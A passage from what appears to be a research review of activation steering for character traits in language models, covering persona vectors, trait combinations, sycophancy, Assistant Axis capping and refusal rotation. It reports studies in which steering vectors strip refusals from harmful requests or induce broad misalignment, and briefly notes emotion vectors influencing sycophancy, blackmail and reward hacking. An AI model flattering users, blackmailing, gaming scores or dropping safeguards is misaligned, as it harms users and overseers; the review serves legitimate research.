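They then compared steering with other methods on PersonalityBench, which has about 90 situational questions per dimension. A judge rates each answer from 1 to 5, and a dimension's score is the sum of the results for its two ends, so the maximum is 10. On Llama-3-8B, steering with persona vectors averaged 9.60 and LoRA fine-tuning 9.61. Prompting with a detailed description of the trait reached 9.43, and prompting with a single adjective reached 8.39. Steering clearly works on this test, but the top three methods are hard to rank because they all score close to the maximum.

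Results from the same benchmark complicate the idea that some traits resist steering. Self-interest barely moved in Qwen, which Feng and colleagues attribute to safety training. But in Llama, the corresponding end of the agreeableness dimension scored 4.75 out of 5. The two tests used different models, questions and rating scales, any of which could explain the difference, but the resistance isn't a fixed property of the trait.

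*PERSONA* also reports that steering leaves MMLU accuracy almost unchanged. It fell from 71% to 70% in Qwen2.5-7B and stayed at 64% in Llama-3.1-8B. The tested system predicts a coefficient for each trait from the prompt and applies only those above 0.5. On MMLU questions it predicted coefficients near zero, so the steering was mostly switched off. The scores therefore provide almost no evidence about how the vectors affect capability when they are active.

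Context may limit these vectors too. In *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs* (2025), Big Five directions were good at detecting personality in a model's activations, but their steering effects depended heavily on context. Explicit personality cues in the prompt consistently overrode them. For example, if a developer steers a model to be outgoing but leaves "be reserved" in the system prompt, the model may still act reserved.

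### Steering two traits at once

A developer usually wants several traits together, such as warmth with honesty. Zeng and colleagues tested all 171 pairs of the 19 generic traits in Qwen3-8B, adding both vectors at layer 20 with a coefficient of 2.5 each. They compared each trait's score in the pair with its best score when steered alone:

- A pair was constructive if both traits scored at least 50 and neither lost more than 20 points.
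- It was dominant if one trait scored at least 50 while the other lost more than 20.
- It was destructive if both lost more than 20.

| Type of pair | Constructive | Dominant | Destructive | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two natural traits | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| One natural, one steerable | 26 | 22 | 0 | 48 |
| Two steerable traits | 35 | 45 | 40 | 120 |
| All pairs | 64 | 67 | 40 | 171 |

Only 37% of the pairs worked as intended. All 40 destructive pairs combined two steerable traits, such as evil with sycophancy or evil with sarcasm. Zeng and colleagues suggest that a natural trait survives when the two vectors interfere because the model expresses it without steering, whereas steerable traits depend on their vectors.

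This is plausible, but it rests on only three natural traits, which seem to be agreeableness, conscientiousness and loquaciousness. The definitions of destructive and dominant pairs also overlap in a way that could favour natural traits. If a natural trait falls from 95 to 65 while its partner falls from 80 to 40, the pair is destructive because both scores dropped by more than 20 points, but it is also dominant because one score is still above 50. If Zeng and colleagues counted such pairs as dominant, a high starting score would make a natural trait's pairs less likely to be labelled destructive. Loquaciousness may have a further advantage, since a model stuck in a loop still produces a lot of text.

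Some pairs may have failed because the combined steering vector was too large. The sum of two perpendicular vectors of equal length is 41% longer than either, and each vector was already at the largest coefficient in the sweep. Without coherence scores, conflict between traits can't be distinguished from text broken by excessive steering. Repeating the test with the length of the combined vector held fixed would separate the two explanations.

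The angle between two vectors was a poor predictor of whether they would combine constructively. Destructive pairs had an average cosine of 0.24, compared with 0.13 for constructive pairs, so vectors that pointed in more similar directions failed more often. Raj had likewise found only a weak link between angles and effects when measuring spillover.

Feng and colleagues had more success with a gentler combination. They held the outgoing vector at a coefficient of 1 and varied the compassionate vector from −1 to 2. Agreeableness rose from 85.3 to 98.4, while extraversion rose only from 84.2 to 86.1. They conclude that the traits are causally independent, but one compatible pair is weak evidence for this, and their own vectors for nervous and careless overlap.

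Other work on the Big Five found more interference. *Controllable and explainable personality sliders for LLMs at inference time* (2026) trains its five vectors in sequence to make them nearly perpendicular, because vectors extracted separately disrupted each other when combined. *Activation Steering with Jungian Cognitive Functions* (2026) cites a finding that Big Five directions depend on one another geometrically. It extracts a new vector for each combination of traits instead of adding single-trait vectors.

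### Sycophancy as several behaviours

A single vector can also cover more than one behaviour. In *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025) separated agreeing with a user's false claim from flattering the user, both of which are usually called sycophancy. In an example of the first, a user believes that 18 − 12 is 5 and the model agrees, even though it can produce the correct answer. They also looked at genuine agreement, where the user is right.

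In one study, researchers used arithmetic and simple facts to build difference-of-means vectors for false agreement, genuine agreement and praise in Qwen3-30B. In the early layers, the vectors for false and genuine agreement were almost identical, with a cosine of about 0.99. By layer 25 the cosine had fallen to about 0.07. The praise vector was nearly perpendicular to both in every layer.

Steering each behaviour changed it strongly and barely affected the other two. The same was true in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-4B, though the side effects were somewhat larger. A developer could therefore remove a model's flattery but not its false agreement, and might not be able to tell from a general sycophancy score which one was removed. The choice of layer also matters, because subtracting an agreement vector at too early a layer could make a model contradict users who are right.

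Mahadik and Skapars (2026), in *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?*, found a similar division using a different method. They trained linear probes, simple classifiers applied to a model's activations, to detect sycophancy in Llama-3.2-3B on each of five datasets, then tested each probe on the other four. The datasets formed two clusters, and probes worked well on datasets in the same cluster but poorly on those in the other. A check on an 8-billion-parameter Llama supported the main findings.

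These experiments tested detection, so they don't show that the clusters need separate steering vectors. Three of the five datasets come from the same benchmark, and each test set had only 22 to 40 examples, so some of the clustering could reflect how people wrote the questions. The clusters also have something in common, since transfer between them improved when Mahadik and Skapars reduced the activations to the three main directions that distinguish sycophantic personas from blunt ones.

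Conversely, several trait names can cover one behaviour. *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors* built vectors for autonomy, tool use, persistence, risk calibration and deference. All five, including the one for deference, mainly made the model more autonomous and less deferential. The persistence vector raised autonomy by 1.29 standard deviations but persistence by only 0.52. Counting steerable traits by name can therefore overstate how many behaviours a developer can control separately.

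### Role vectors that reduce sycophancy

A steering vector can reduce sycophancy even if it wasn't built to. *Playing Devil's Advocate* (Kelkar, Kakaria and colleagues, 2026) compared a CAA vector built from about 2,000 sycophancy questions with ready-made vectors for the sceptic, devil's advocate and judge roles, which came from the library released with *The Assistant Axis*.

The test used 300 philosophical questions in which the user states an opinion and the model chooses between two answers. Kelkar and colleagues measured how often the model sided with the user. They also measured a logit score, the log-probability of the user's answer minus that of the alternative. They chose the steering coefficients using questions that were mostly not in the test. The table gives changes from the unsteered model, with rates in percentage points.

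| Vector | Logit score, Gemma 2 27B | Agreement rate, Gemma 2 27B | Logit score, Qwen3-32B | Agreement rate, Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dedicated | −0.88 | −8.9 | −1.97 | −20.9 |
| Sceptic | −0.71 | −9.6 | −1.82 | −18.1 |
| Devil's advocate | −0.52 | −8.7 | −2.27 | −16.6 |
| Judge | −0.56 | −9.3 | −1.70 | −4.4 |
| Random, average of ten | −0.15 | +3.0 | −0.76 | −1.6 |

By the logit score, the three roles averaged 68% of the dedicated vector's effect in Gemma and 98% in Qwen. By the agreement rate, they slightly exceeded the dedicated vector's effect in Gemma but averaged only 62% of it in Qwen, where the judge vector shifted the probabilities without changing many answers.

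In Qwen, random vectors applied at the same strength as the dedicated vector lowered the logit score by 1.10 on average, more than half of the dedicated vector's effect. Random vectors affected Gemma much less, but its result is ambiguous for another reason. Gemma tended strongly to choose whichever answer came first, and each question appeared in both orders, so a model that always chose the first answer would agree with the user 50% of the time. Steering lowered Gemma's agreement from 59.7% to about 50%. It may have stopped Gemma from deferring to the user, as intended, or it may have made Gemma's answers no longer depend on the question.

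Kelkar and colleagues also asked Qwen about 16 true and false factual claims, to check that steering hadn't made it disagree with everything. Qwen answered all 16 correctly without steering and with the sceptic and judge vectors. With the devil's advocate vector, 13 answers were correct and three were unclear. This check can detect a model that contradicts everyone, but 16 easy facts can't rule out a loss of a few points on MMLU or GSM8K, and Kelkar and colleagues ran no general capability tests.

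The role vectors were nearly perpendicular to the dedicated sycophancy vector, which adds to the evidence that very different vectors can have similar effects. A role's name did not reliably indicate its effect. Steering towards a peacekeeper, a pacifist or a collaborator did not reliably make Gemma more sycophantic. Steering Gemma towards the scientist and contrarian roles reduced sycophancy, but Qwen had to be steered away from them to get the same effect. A developer who reused Gemma's settings in Qwen could therefore make Qwen more sycophantic.

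### Vectors that cause broad misalignment

A steering vector from a narrow source can have much wider effects. In *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment*, Cao, Lou and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models to write insecure code, computed the average change in their activations, and steered the original models with it. The table gives the percentage of harmful requests in the StrongREJECT collection that received a harmful and coherent answer.

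| Model | Original | Fine-tuned | Original, steered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 0.0 | 11.5 | 18.2 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.3 | 13.4 | 19.8 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.0 | 19.8 | 23.3 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 1.6 | 21.7 | 57.5 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 2.9 | 1.9 | 11.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2.2 | 0.6 | 20.5 |

Steering did more damage in every model than the fine-tuning that produced the steering vector. This is likely in part because the coefficient of 3 added three times the average shift that fine-tuning had produced at the steered layers. Vectors from fine-tuning on secure code had no comparable effect, so the content of the training data matters. That control would be weaker if fine-tuning on secure code changes the activations less, because its vector would then be shorter and add a smaller shift.

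In a sweep of steering coefficients on Qwen3.5-27B, the share of harmful answers rose from 0.3% at a coefficient of 1 to 37.4% at 2.5, then fell to 12.8% at 3 and zero at 5. Average coherence fell from 94 to 4 between coefficients of 1 and 5. Almost nothing the model wrote at 5 was intelligible, yet it would have passed a safety test that counted only harmful answers.

Cao and colleagues call the effect emergent misalignment, but researchers usually test for that with harmless questions. The paper's two benchmarks, StrongREJECT and HEx-PHI, consist of harmful requests. The results therefore show that the steered models stopped refusing across many subjects, but not that they would turn malicious in an ordinary conversation. The loss of refusals resembles the spillover onto refusals in earlier benchmarks.

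Ordinary personality vectors seem to affect refusals much less. When Feng and colleagues steered Qwen2.5-7B with their Big Five vectors at a coefficient of 1, the success rate of harmful requests ranged from 20.5% with the vector for a preference for routine to 29.8% with its opposite, the inventive vector. Without steering, the rate was 25.3%.

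## Evidence from other model families and larger models

Most of the evidence on character traits comes from models with about 7 or 8 billion parameters. A developer who wants to steer a different model has three questions, and each needs its own evidence:

- Does the recipe work there? A researcher has to extract a new vector in the new model and show that it changes the trait more than random vectors of the same length do.
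- Do the same settings work? The researcher has to fix the relative depth and relative dose in advance. Searching for good settings in each model shows only that good settings exist.
- Is the cost the same? The researcher has to compare benchmark losses at an equal change in the trait, because a model that barely responds to steering will also look undamaged.

Comparisons between models rarely isolate the cause of a difference. Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 3 32B differ in size, but also in training data, architecture and post-training (the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant). It is fairer to test the effect of size on two models from one release, and the effect of post-training on snapshots of one model from before and after it. Even within one release, the larger model usually has more layers, so "the same layer" can mean the same layer number or the same relative depth.

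### The Assistant Axis in three families

*The Assistant Axis*, by Christina Lu and colleagues, has some of the best evidence that the extraction recipe works in larger models from different companies. They used Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. Besides the 240 traits, they studied 275 roles, such as consultant, jester and ghost. They prompted each model to play each role, collected 1,200 responses per role, and averaged the activations to get a vector for that role.

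They then looked for the directions along which the role vectors differed most. In all three models, the main direction separated assistant-like roles, such as reviewer, from fantastical ones, such as bard. The roles' positions along it were nearly the same across models, with pairwise correlations above 0.92. Agreement was weaker for finer distinctions. On the third direction, Qwen and Llama correlated at only 0.56, and Gemma's direction was almost unrelated to either.

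The Assistant Axis is the model's average activation when it behaves normally, minus the average of the role vectors. Pushing the models away from the Assistant made all three more likely to take on other identities. Qwen tended to invent a human life, with a birthplace and years of work experience. Gemma more often took on nonhuman characters, and Llama took on human and nonhuman identities equally often.

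### Capping instead of adding

Constant steering towards the Assistant made the models safer, but Anthropic warns that it risks harming their capabilities. Lu and colleagues therefore developed activation capping, which sets a minimum τ for the projection on the axis. With $\mathbf{v}$ scaled to length 1, their formula is equivalent to

$$\mathbf{h}'=\mathbf{h}+\max(\tau-\mathbf{h}\cdot\mathbf{v},\,0)\,\mathbf{v}$$

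Suppose the minimum is 5 and three tokens have projections of 2, 4.9 and 7. Adding a vector of length 3 moves them to 5, 7.9 and 10. Capping raises the first two to 5 and leaves the third at 7, so a token just below the minimum hardly changes. The target method that damaged Llama's MMLU score under honesty steering would have pushed that token far past the minimum.

Lu and colleagues set the minimum by recording projections while the models played roles or behaved normally, then trying several percentiles of those projections. The 25th percentile worked best in both Qwen and Llama. They report that it is also roughly the average projection of ordinary Assistant responses. If so, many ordinary tokens fall below the minimum and capping changes them too, which is more interference than Anthropic's phrase "light-touch intervention" suggests.

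For the safety test, they used 1,100 prompts that told the model to play a character likely to comply with a harmful request. *Assistants That Assist Consistently*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, gives the results for each model:

| Model | Layers capped | Harmful responses without capping | Harmful responses with capping | Example benchmark result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 32B | 46–53 of 64 | 83% | 41% | GSM8K, 81% → 83% |
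| Llama 3.3 70B | 56–71 of 80 | 65% | 33% | EQ-Bench, 83.1% → 84.1% |

These are reductions of about half, which matches Anthropic's summary. The study itself reports nearly 60%. It gives no capping results for Gemma.

Performance also held up on IFEval and MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. These results are stronger evidence than an unchanged MMLU score alone, because capping acted on every token and GSM8K and IFEval require written answers. EQ-Bench tests emotional intelligence, a softer skill that Lu and colleagues suspected capping might weaken.

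The small gains are less meaningful. Lu and colleagues tried many layer ranges and thresholds, and appear to have picked the best setting using the same prompts and benchmarks on which they report results. In a related experiment, switching the software that ran the models lowered scores by 2–3%, as much as the gain on GSM8K.

The result is also weak evidence of how much adding a new trait would reduce capabilities. Capping moves a model back towards its normal behaviour, and Lu and colleagues found that coding and how-to questions already keep it there. The model probably needs little correction on a maths problem. Making the same model sarcastic would mean pushing it away from its normal behaviour on every question.

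A 25th-percentile threshold suited both models, but Llama needed capping at twice as many layers. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) found that thresholds calibrated in English don't transfer to other languages in Qwen 3 32B. If a language's ordinary responses lie below the English threshold, capping will alter them even when the model hasn't drifted. A developer would need to recalibrate for each language as well as each model.

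### Persona vectors during pretraining

*Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues, 2026) extracted vectors for evil, sycophancy, impoliteness and humour from two open models, OLMo-3-7B and the multilingual Apertus-8B. The developers of both models had released snapshots from training.

A model at this stage doesn't reliably follow system prompts, so they described a character called Alex and had the model continue a sentence about him. For evil, they described Alex as wanting to cause harm, and the sentence might begin with him finding a neighbour's lost wallet. As in the original recipe, a judge discarded responses that were incoherent or didn't show the trait.

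In OLMo, usable vectors appeared within the first 0.22% of pretraining, after about 13 billion of 6.1 trillion tokens. They may form earlier, but the method cannot find them until the model can write coherent text. Humour developed much later than evil and was still weak at the end of pretraining. In Apertus, vectors worked in the earliest released snapshot, taken 1.4% of the way through pretraining.

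Early vectors could also steer the finished OLMo assistant, although the earliest had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with those from the end of pretraining. In Apertus, early vectors for sycophancy and impoliteness mostly still worked, but evil vectors from before the model had trained on 13 trillion of its 15 trillion tokens had almost no effect on the finished assistant.

In OLMo, the real vectors had 3 to 10 times as much effect as random vectors and vectors from shuffled labels at matching strength, which makes the result more convincing. The recipe therefore works in two more model families, and it doesn't require post-training to have created the traits.

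The settings carried over less well. Moskvoretskii and colleagues scaled the vectors so that the coefficient was the relative dose, and chose new doses after post-training:

| Model and trait | Layer | Dose before post-training | Dose after post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3-7B, evil | 16 | 0.5 | 0.55 |
| Apertus-8B, evil | 16 | 0.2 early, 0.5 later | 0.3 |
| Apertus-8B, sycophancy | 16 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
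| Apertus-8B, impoliteness | 20 | 0.15 | 0.7 |

Here the size, architecture and layer stay the same, but the dose for impoliteness rises almost fivefold. The prompts also changed, from continuing a sentence to answering in a chat, and Moskvoretskii and colleagues don't claim to have found the best dose in each case. Still, if post-training can change a model's suitable dose this much, a dose from another company's model is only a starting point.

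They measured coherence most fully for the evil vector in OLMo, which they extracted separately from descriptions of Alex, short dialogues, stories, and a combination of all three.

| Source of the vector | Average gain in evil score | Average coherence |
|---|---|---|
| Description | 12.8 | 56.0 |
| Dialogue | 9.9 | 70.7 |
| Story | 12.2 | 71.6 |
| Combined | 12.4 | 64.4 |

The story vector had nearly the same effect as the description vector, with coherence more than 15 points higher, a large difference for a choice most studies never vary. But we can't tell from this comparison how much steering reduced coherence, because it gives no score for the unsteered model, and untuned models ramble even without steering. The responses were also at most 64 tokens long, and the study included no capability benchmarks.

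### Rotation and the Qwen2.5-3B outlier

*Angular Steering*, by Vu and Nguyen, covers six models from the Llama 3, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2 families, with 3 to 14 billion parameters. Its main target was refusal, so it is indirect evidence about character traits. The method rotates part of the activation within a flat plane. One axis of the plane is the refusal direction, and the other captures how that direction varies between layers. If $\mathbf{p}$ is the activation's projection on the plane, and $\mathbf{b}_1$ and $\mathbf{b}_2$ are perpendicular unit vectors in it, then

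$$\mathbf{h}'=\mathbf{h}-\mathbf{p}+\lVert\mathbf{p}\rVert(\cos\theta\,\mathbf{b}_1+\sin\theta\,\mathbf{b}_2)$$

The angle θ replaces the coefficient. Rotation preserves the activation's length and can't move it by more than twice the length of $\mathbf{p}$. An adaptive version rotates only activations that already point towards refusal.

Vu and Nguyen tested the adaptive version at 10-degree intervals around the full circle, using small versions of six benchmarks, including MMLU, GSM8K and HellaSwag. Scores mostly stayed close to the unsteered model's and were sometimes higher. With 100 questions per benchmark, a score of 65% has a margin of error of about nine points, so the tests could easily miss a modest loss.

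Qwen2.5-3B was the exception. Its scores fell on every benchmark at angles between about 160 and 280 degrees, too consistently for small samples to explain. Vu and Nguyen attribute the fall to interference. A small model has less room to keep features apart, so the refusal plane may also contain features the model needs for other tasks.

Small size alone doesn't explain the loss, because Llama-3.2-3B is about the same size and showed no comparable fall. But size may contribute, because the non-adaptive version made both 3B models incoherent over a wide range of angles, while the models with 7 to 14 billion parameters stayed coherent throughout. Of the two 3B models, Qwen had perplexity well above normal for more than half of the circle. Llama's stayed closer to normal, although it sometimes answered English prompts with refusals in other languages.

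Comparing two small models can't separate the effect of size from that of family, and Vu and Nguyen didn't measure interference directly. A better test would be to try several refusal planes in Qwen2.5-3B. If one of them controlled refusal without lowering the benchmark scores, the original choice of plane would explain the lower scores better than the model's size would.

### Different sizes within one family

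Researchers disagree about whether larger models are harder to steer. Ali, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling laws for activation steering with Llama 2 models and refusal mechanisms*, found that they are. They used CAA to steer refusal in the 7B, 13B and 70B chat models and fitted a curve to the largest effect in each:

$$y=0.081+2.4\,e^{-0.42x}$$

With $x$ in billions of parameters, the curve gives effects of about 0.21, 0.09 and 0.08. Almost all of the decline is between 7B and 13B. The curve has three adjustable constants and was fitted to only three models, so the close fit is no evidence for a scaling law. Ali and colleagues suggest that the extra computation in larger models drowns out the vector. The decline could also come from a weaker relative dose, or from a larger model already refusing nearly everything. Their study used only multiple-choice questions and didn't measure capability.

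By contrast, *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) found that steering worked better in larger models of the Pythia family. The number of steerable concepts rose from 5 of 23 in the 160-million-parameter model to 9 of 23 at 6.9 billion, with little change after 2.8 billion. The average effect more than tripled. These concepts have single-word answers, such as categories, so the result may not apply to traits that a model expresses over several paragraphs. The largest gains also came in Pythia models much smaller than the Llama models.

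Deshpande, Giyahchi and colleagues (2026) provide the closest comparison for traits in *Activation Steering for Synthetic Data Generation*. They steered OLMo-2 7B and 32B towards hallucination, sycophancy, toxicity and unfaithfulness to a source text, using four methods of extracting the vector. They report that the smaller model consistently steered better, but it was significantly better in only 8 of the 16 combinations of trait and extraction method, while the larger model was better in 2.

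Deshpande and colleagues measured coherence and also the diversity of responses, which other studies overlook. Stronger steering made the responses more alike. A model that gives every user the same joke could score well for both humour and coherence, so developers should check diversity too. They steered every layer with the same set of coefficients in both models, which doesn't guarantee the same relative steering strength.

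Wu and colleagues found in Qwen3 that an apparent effect of model size can vanish when researchers correct for the dose, the layer or the readout. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) cites earlier findings that larger models aren't necessarily more steerable. These results don't support a general rule that steering weakens or strengthens with model size.

There is somewhat better evidence that larger models lose less when steered. In Sprejer's exam experiment, Auto Steer changed behaviour by similar amounts in the two Llama models, but the 8B lost 46% of its accuracy above chance, compared with 20% for the 70B. In Liscio's tests, the smaller Llama also lost far more coherence than the 70B when steered towards security. When Yang and colleagues steered Gemma models, the 9B lost less fluency but more relevance than the 2B.

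These comparisons have weaknesses. Sprejer's Llama models came from different releases, Yang's group steered the two Gemmas at very different relative depths, and none of the three studies matched the relative dose. Preventative steering barely changed MMLU in either Qwen2.5-7B or 14B, so that result shows no sign of a size effect. Steering can also greatly reduce a large model's performance. A fixed push towards honesty lowered Llama-3.3-70B's MMLU score by about 13 points.

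### Emotion vectors in Claude Sonnet 4.5

The models above all have publicly available weights, but Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) steered Anthropic's commercial model Claude Sonnet 4.5 in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*. Claude wrote 1,200 short stories for each of 171 emotions, about characters experiencing that emotion. To get a vector for each emotion, the researchers averaged the activations from its stories and subtracted the average across all emotions. They then removed directions along which activations varied strongly in emotionally neutral text, to reduce unrelated content in the vectors.

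In the main steering test, Claude chose between pairs drawn from 64 activities, such as formatting data or helping someone commit fraud. The researchers added an emotion vector to the tokens describing half of the activities and converted Claude's choices into Elo ratings. The "blissful" vector raised the steered activities' ratings by an average of 212 points, which would increase a 50% chance of being chosen to about 77%. The "hostile" vector lowered them by 303 points, which would reduce a 50% chance to about 15%. Across 35 emotions, the effect of steering had a correlation of 0.85 with how well the emotion's activation had predicted Claude's preferences before steering.

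This is good evidence that difference-of-means vectors can change the behaviour of a large commercial model. Sofroniew and colleagues also report that emotion vectors influence sycophancy, blackmail and reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored).

The preference experiment is weak evidence about a safe dose. The researchers steered several middle layers at a relative dose of 0.5, more than three times the largest dose that Qwen2.5-7B tolerated when Bhandari and Wade steered the length of its reasoning. But the steering applied only to the tokens that described an activity, and Claude answered by choosing A or B, so the test couldn't show damage to a long answer. The experiment included no capability benchmark. Emotions also differ from lasting character traits, so a vector for calm may not make a model even-tempered throughout a conversation.

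### Which models and traits researchers have covered

The table lists the main combinations of model and trait, with the measures of capability and text quality that researchers used.

| Model | Traits or behaviours | Costs measured |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B | Evil, sycophancy, hallucination, humour, Big Five | MMLU, IFEval, GSM8K, perplexity, coherence |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Sycophancy, hallucination | MMLU, coherence |
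| Llama 2 7B, Mistral 7B | Sycophancy, hallucination and five other behaviours | MMLU, ARC-Challenge, HellaSwag, GSM8K, perplexity |
| Llama 2 70B | Refusal | None |
| Gemma 2 2B and 9B | 500 concepts, mostly topics and styles | Eleven side effects, including MMLU and mathematics |
| OLMo-3-7B, Apertus-8B | Evil, sycophancy, impoliteness, humour | Coherence |
| OLMo-2 7B and 32B | Hallucination, sycophancy, toxicity, unfaithfulness | Coherence, diversity |
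| Qwen3-8B, gpt-oss-20b | 53 traits | None reported |
| Gemma 2 27B | Assistant Axis, roles that reduce sycophancy | None |
| Qwen3-32B | Assistant Axis, roles that reduce sycophancy | IFEval, MMLU-Pro, GSM8K and EQ-Bench, for capping only |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Honesty, compassion | MMLU, MT-Bench, AlpacaEval, coherence |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Honesty, compassion, civility, Assistant Axis, 14 styles and traits | MMLU, MT-Bench, AlpacaEval, coherence; IFEval, MMLU-Pro, GSM8K and EQ-Bench for capping |
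| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Emotions | None in the preference experiment |

*Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) measures how steering each of 67 behaviours affects the others in three open models. The effects were often asymmetric. For example, steering one behaviour could strengthen a second, while steering the second weakened the first. The angle between the two steering vectors can't explain this asymmetry, because it is the same whichever behaviour is steered. A change in another behaviour isn't necessarily a loss of ability, so these results can't replace a capability benchmark.

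The largest gap concerns evil, sycophancy and hallucination, the best-known traits. The table has no MMLU or GSM8K results for steering these traits in models with more than 14 billion parameters, and none for evil above 8 billion. The 14B result comes from preventative steering, which nobody in these studies tried on a larger model.

Mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of their many subnetworks, are another gap in the evidence. The 53-trait survey included one, gpt-oss-20b, but reported neither coherence nor benchmark scores. Lu and colleagues say they didn't test mixture-of-experts models, frontier models, or models trained to reason at length before answering. They did test Qwen 3, which can reason this way, but with that mode switched off. Long reasoning is a particular concern because a vector applied to every token can cause an error at any of the thousands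 of tokens before the answer begins.
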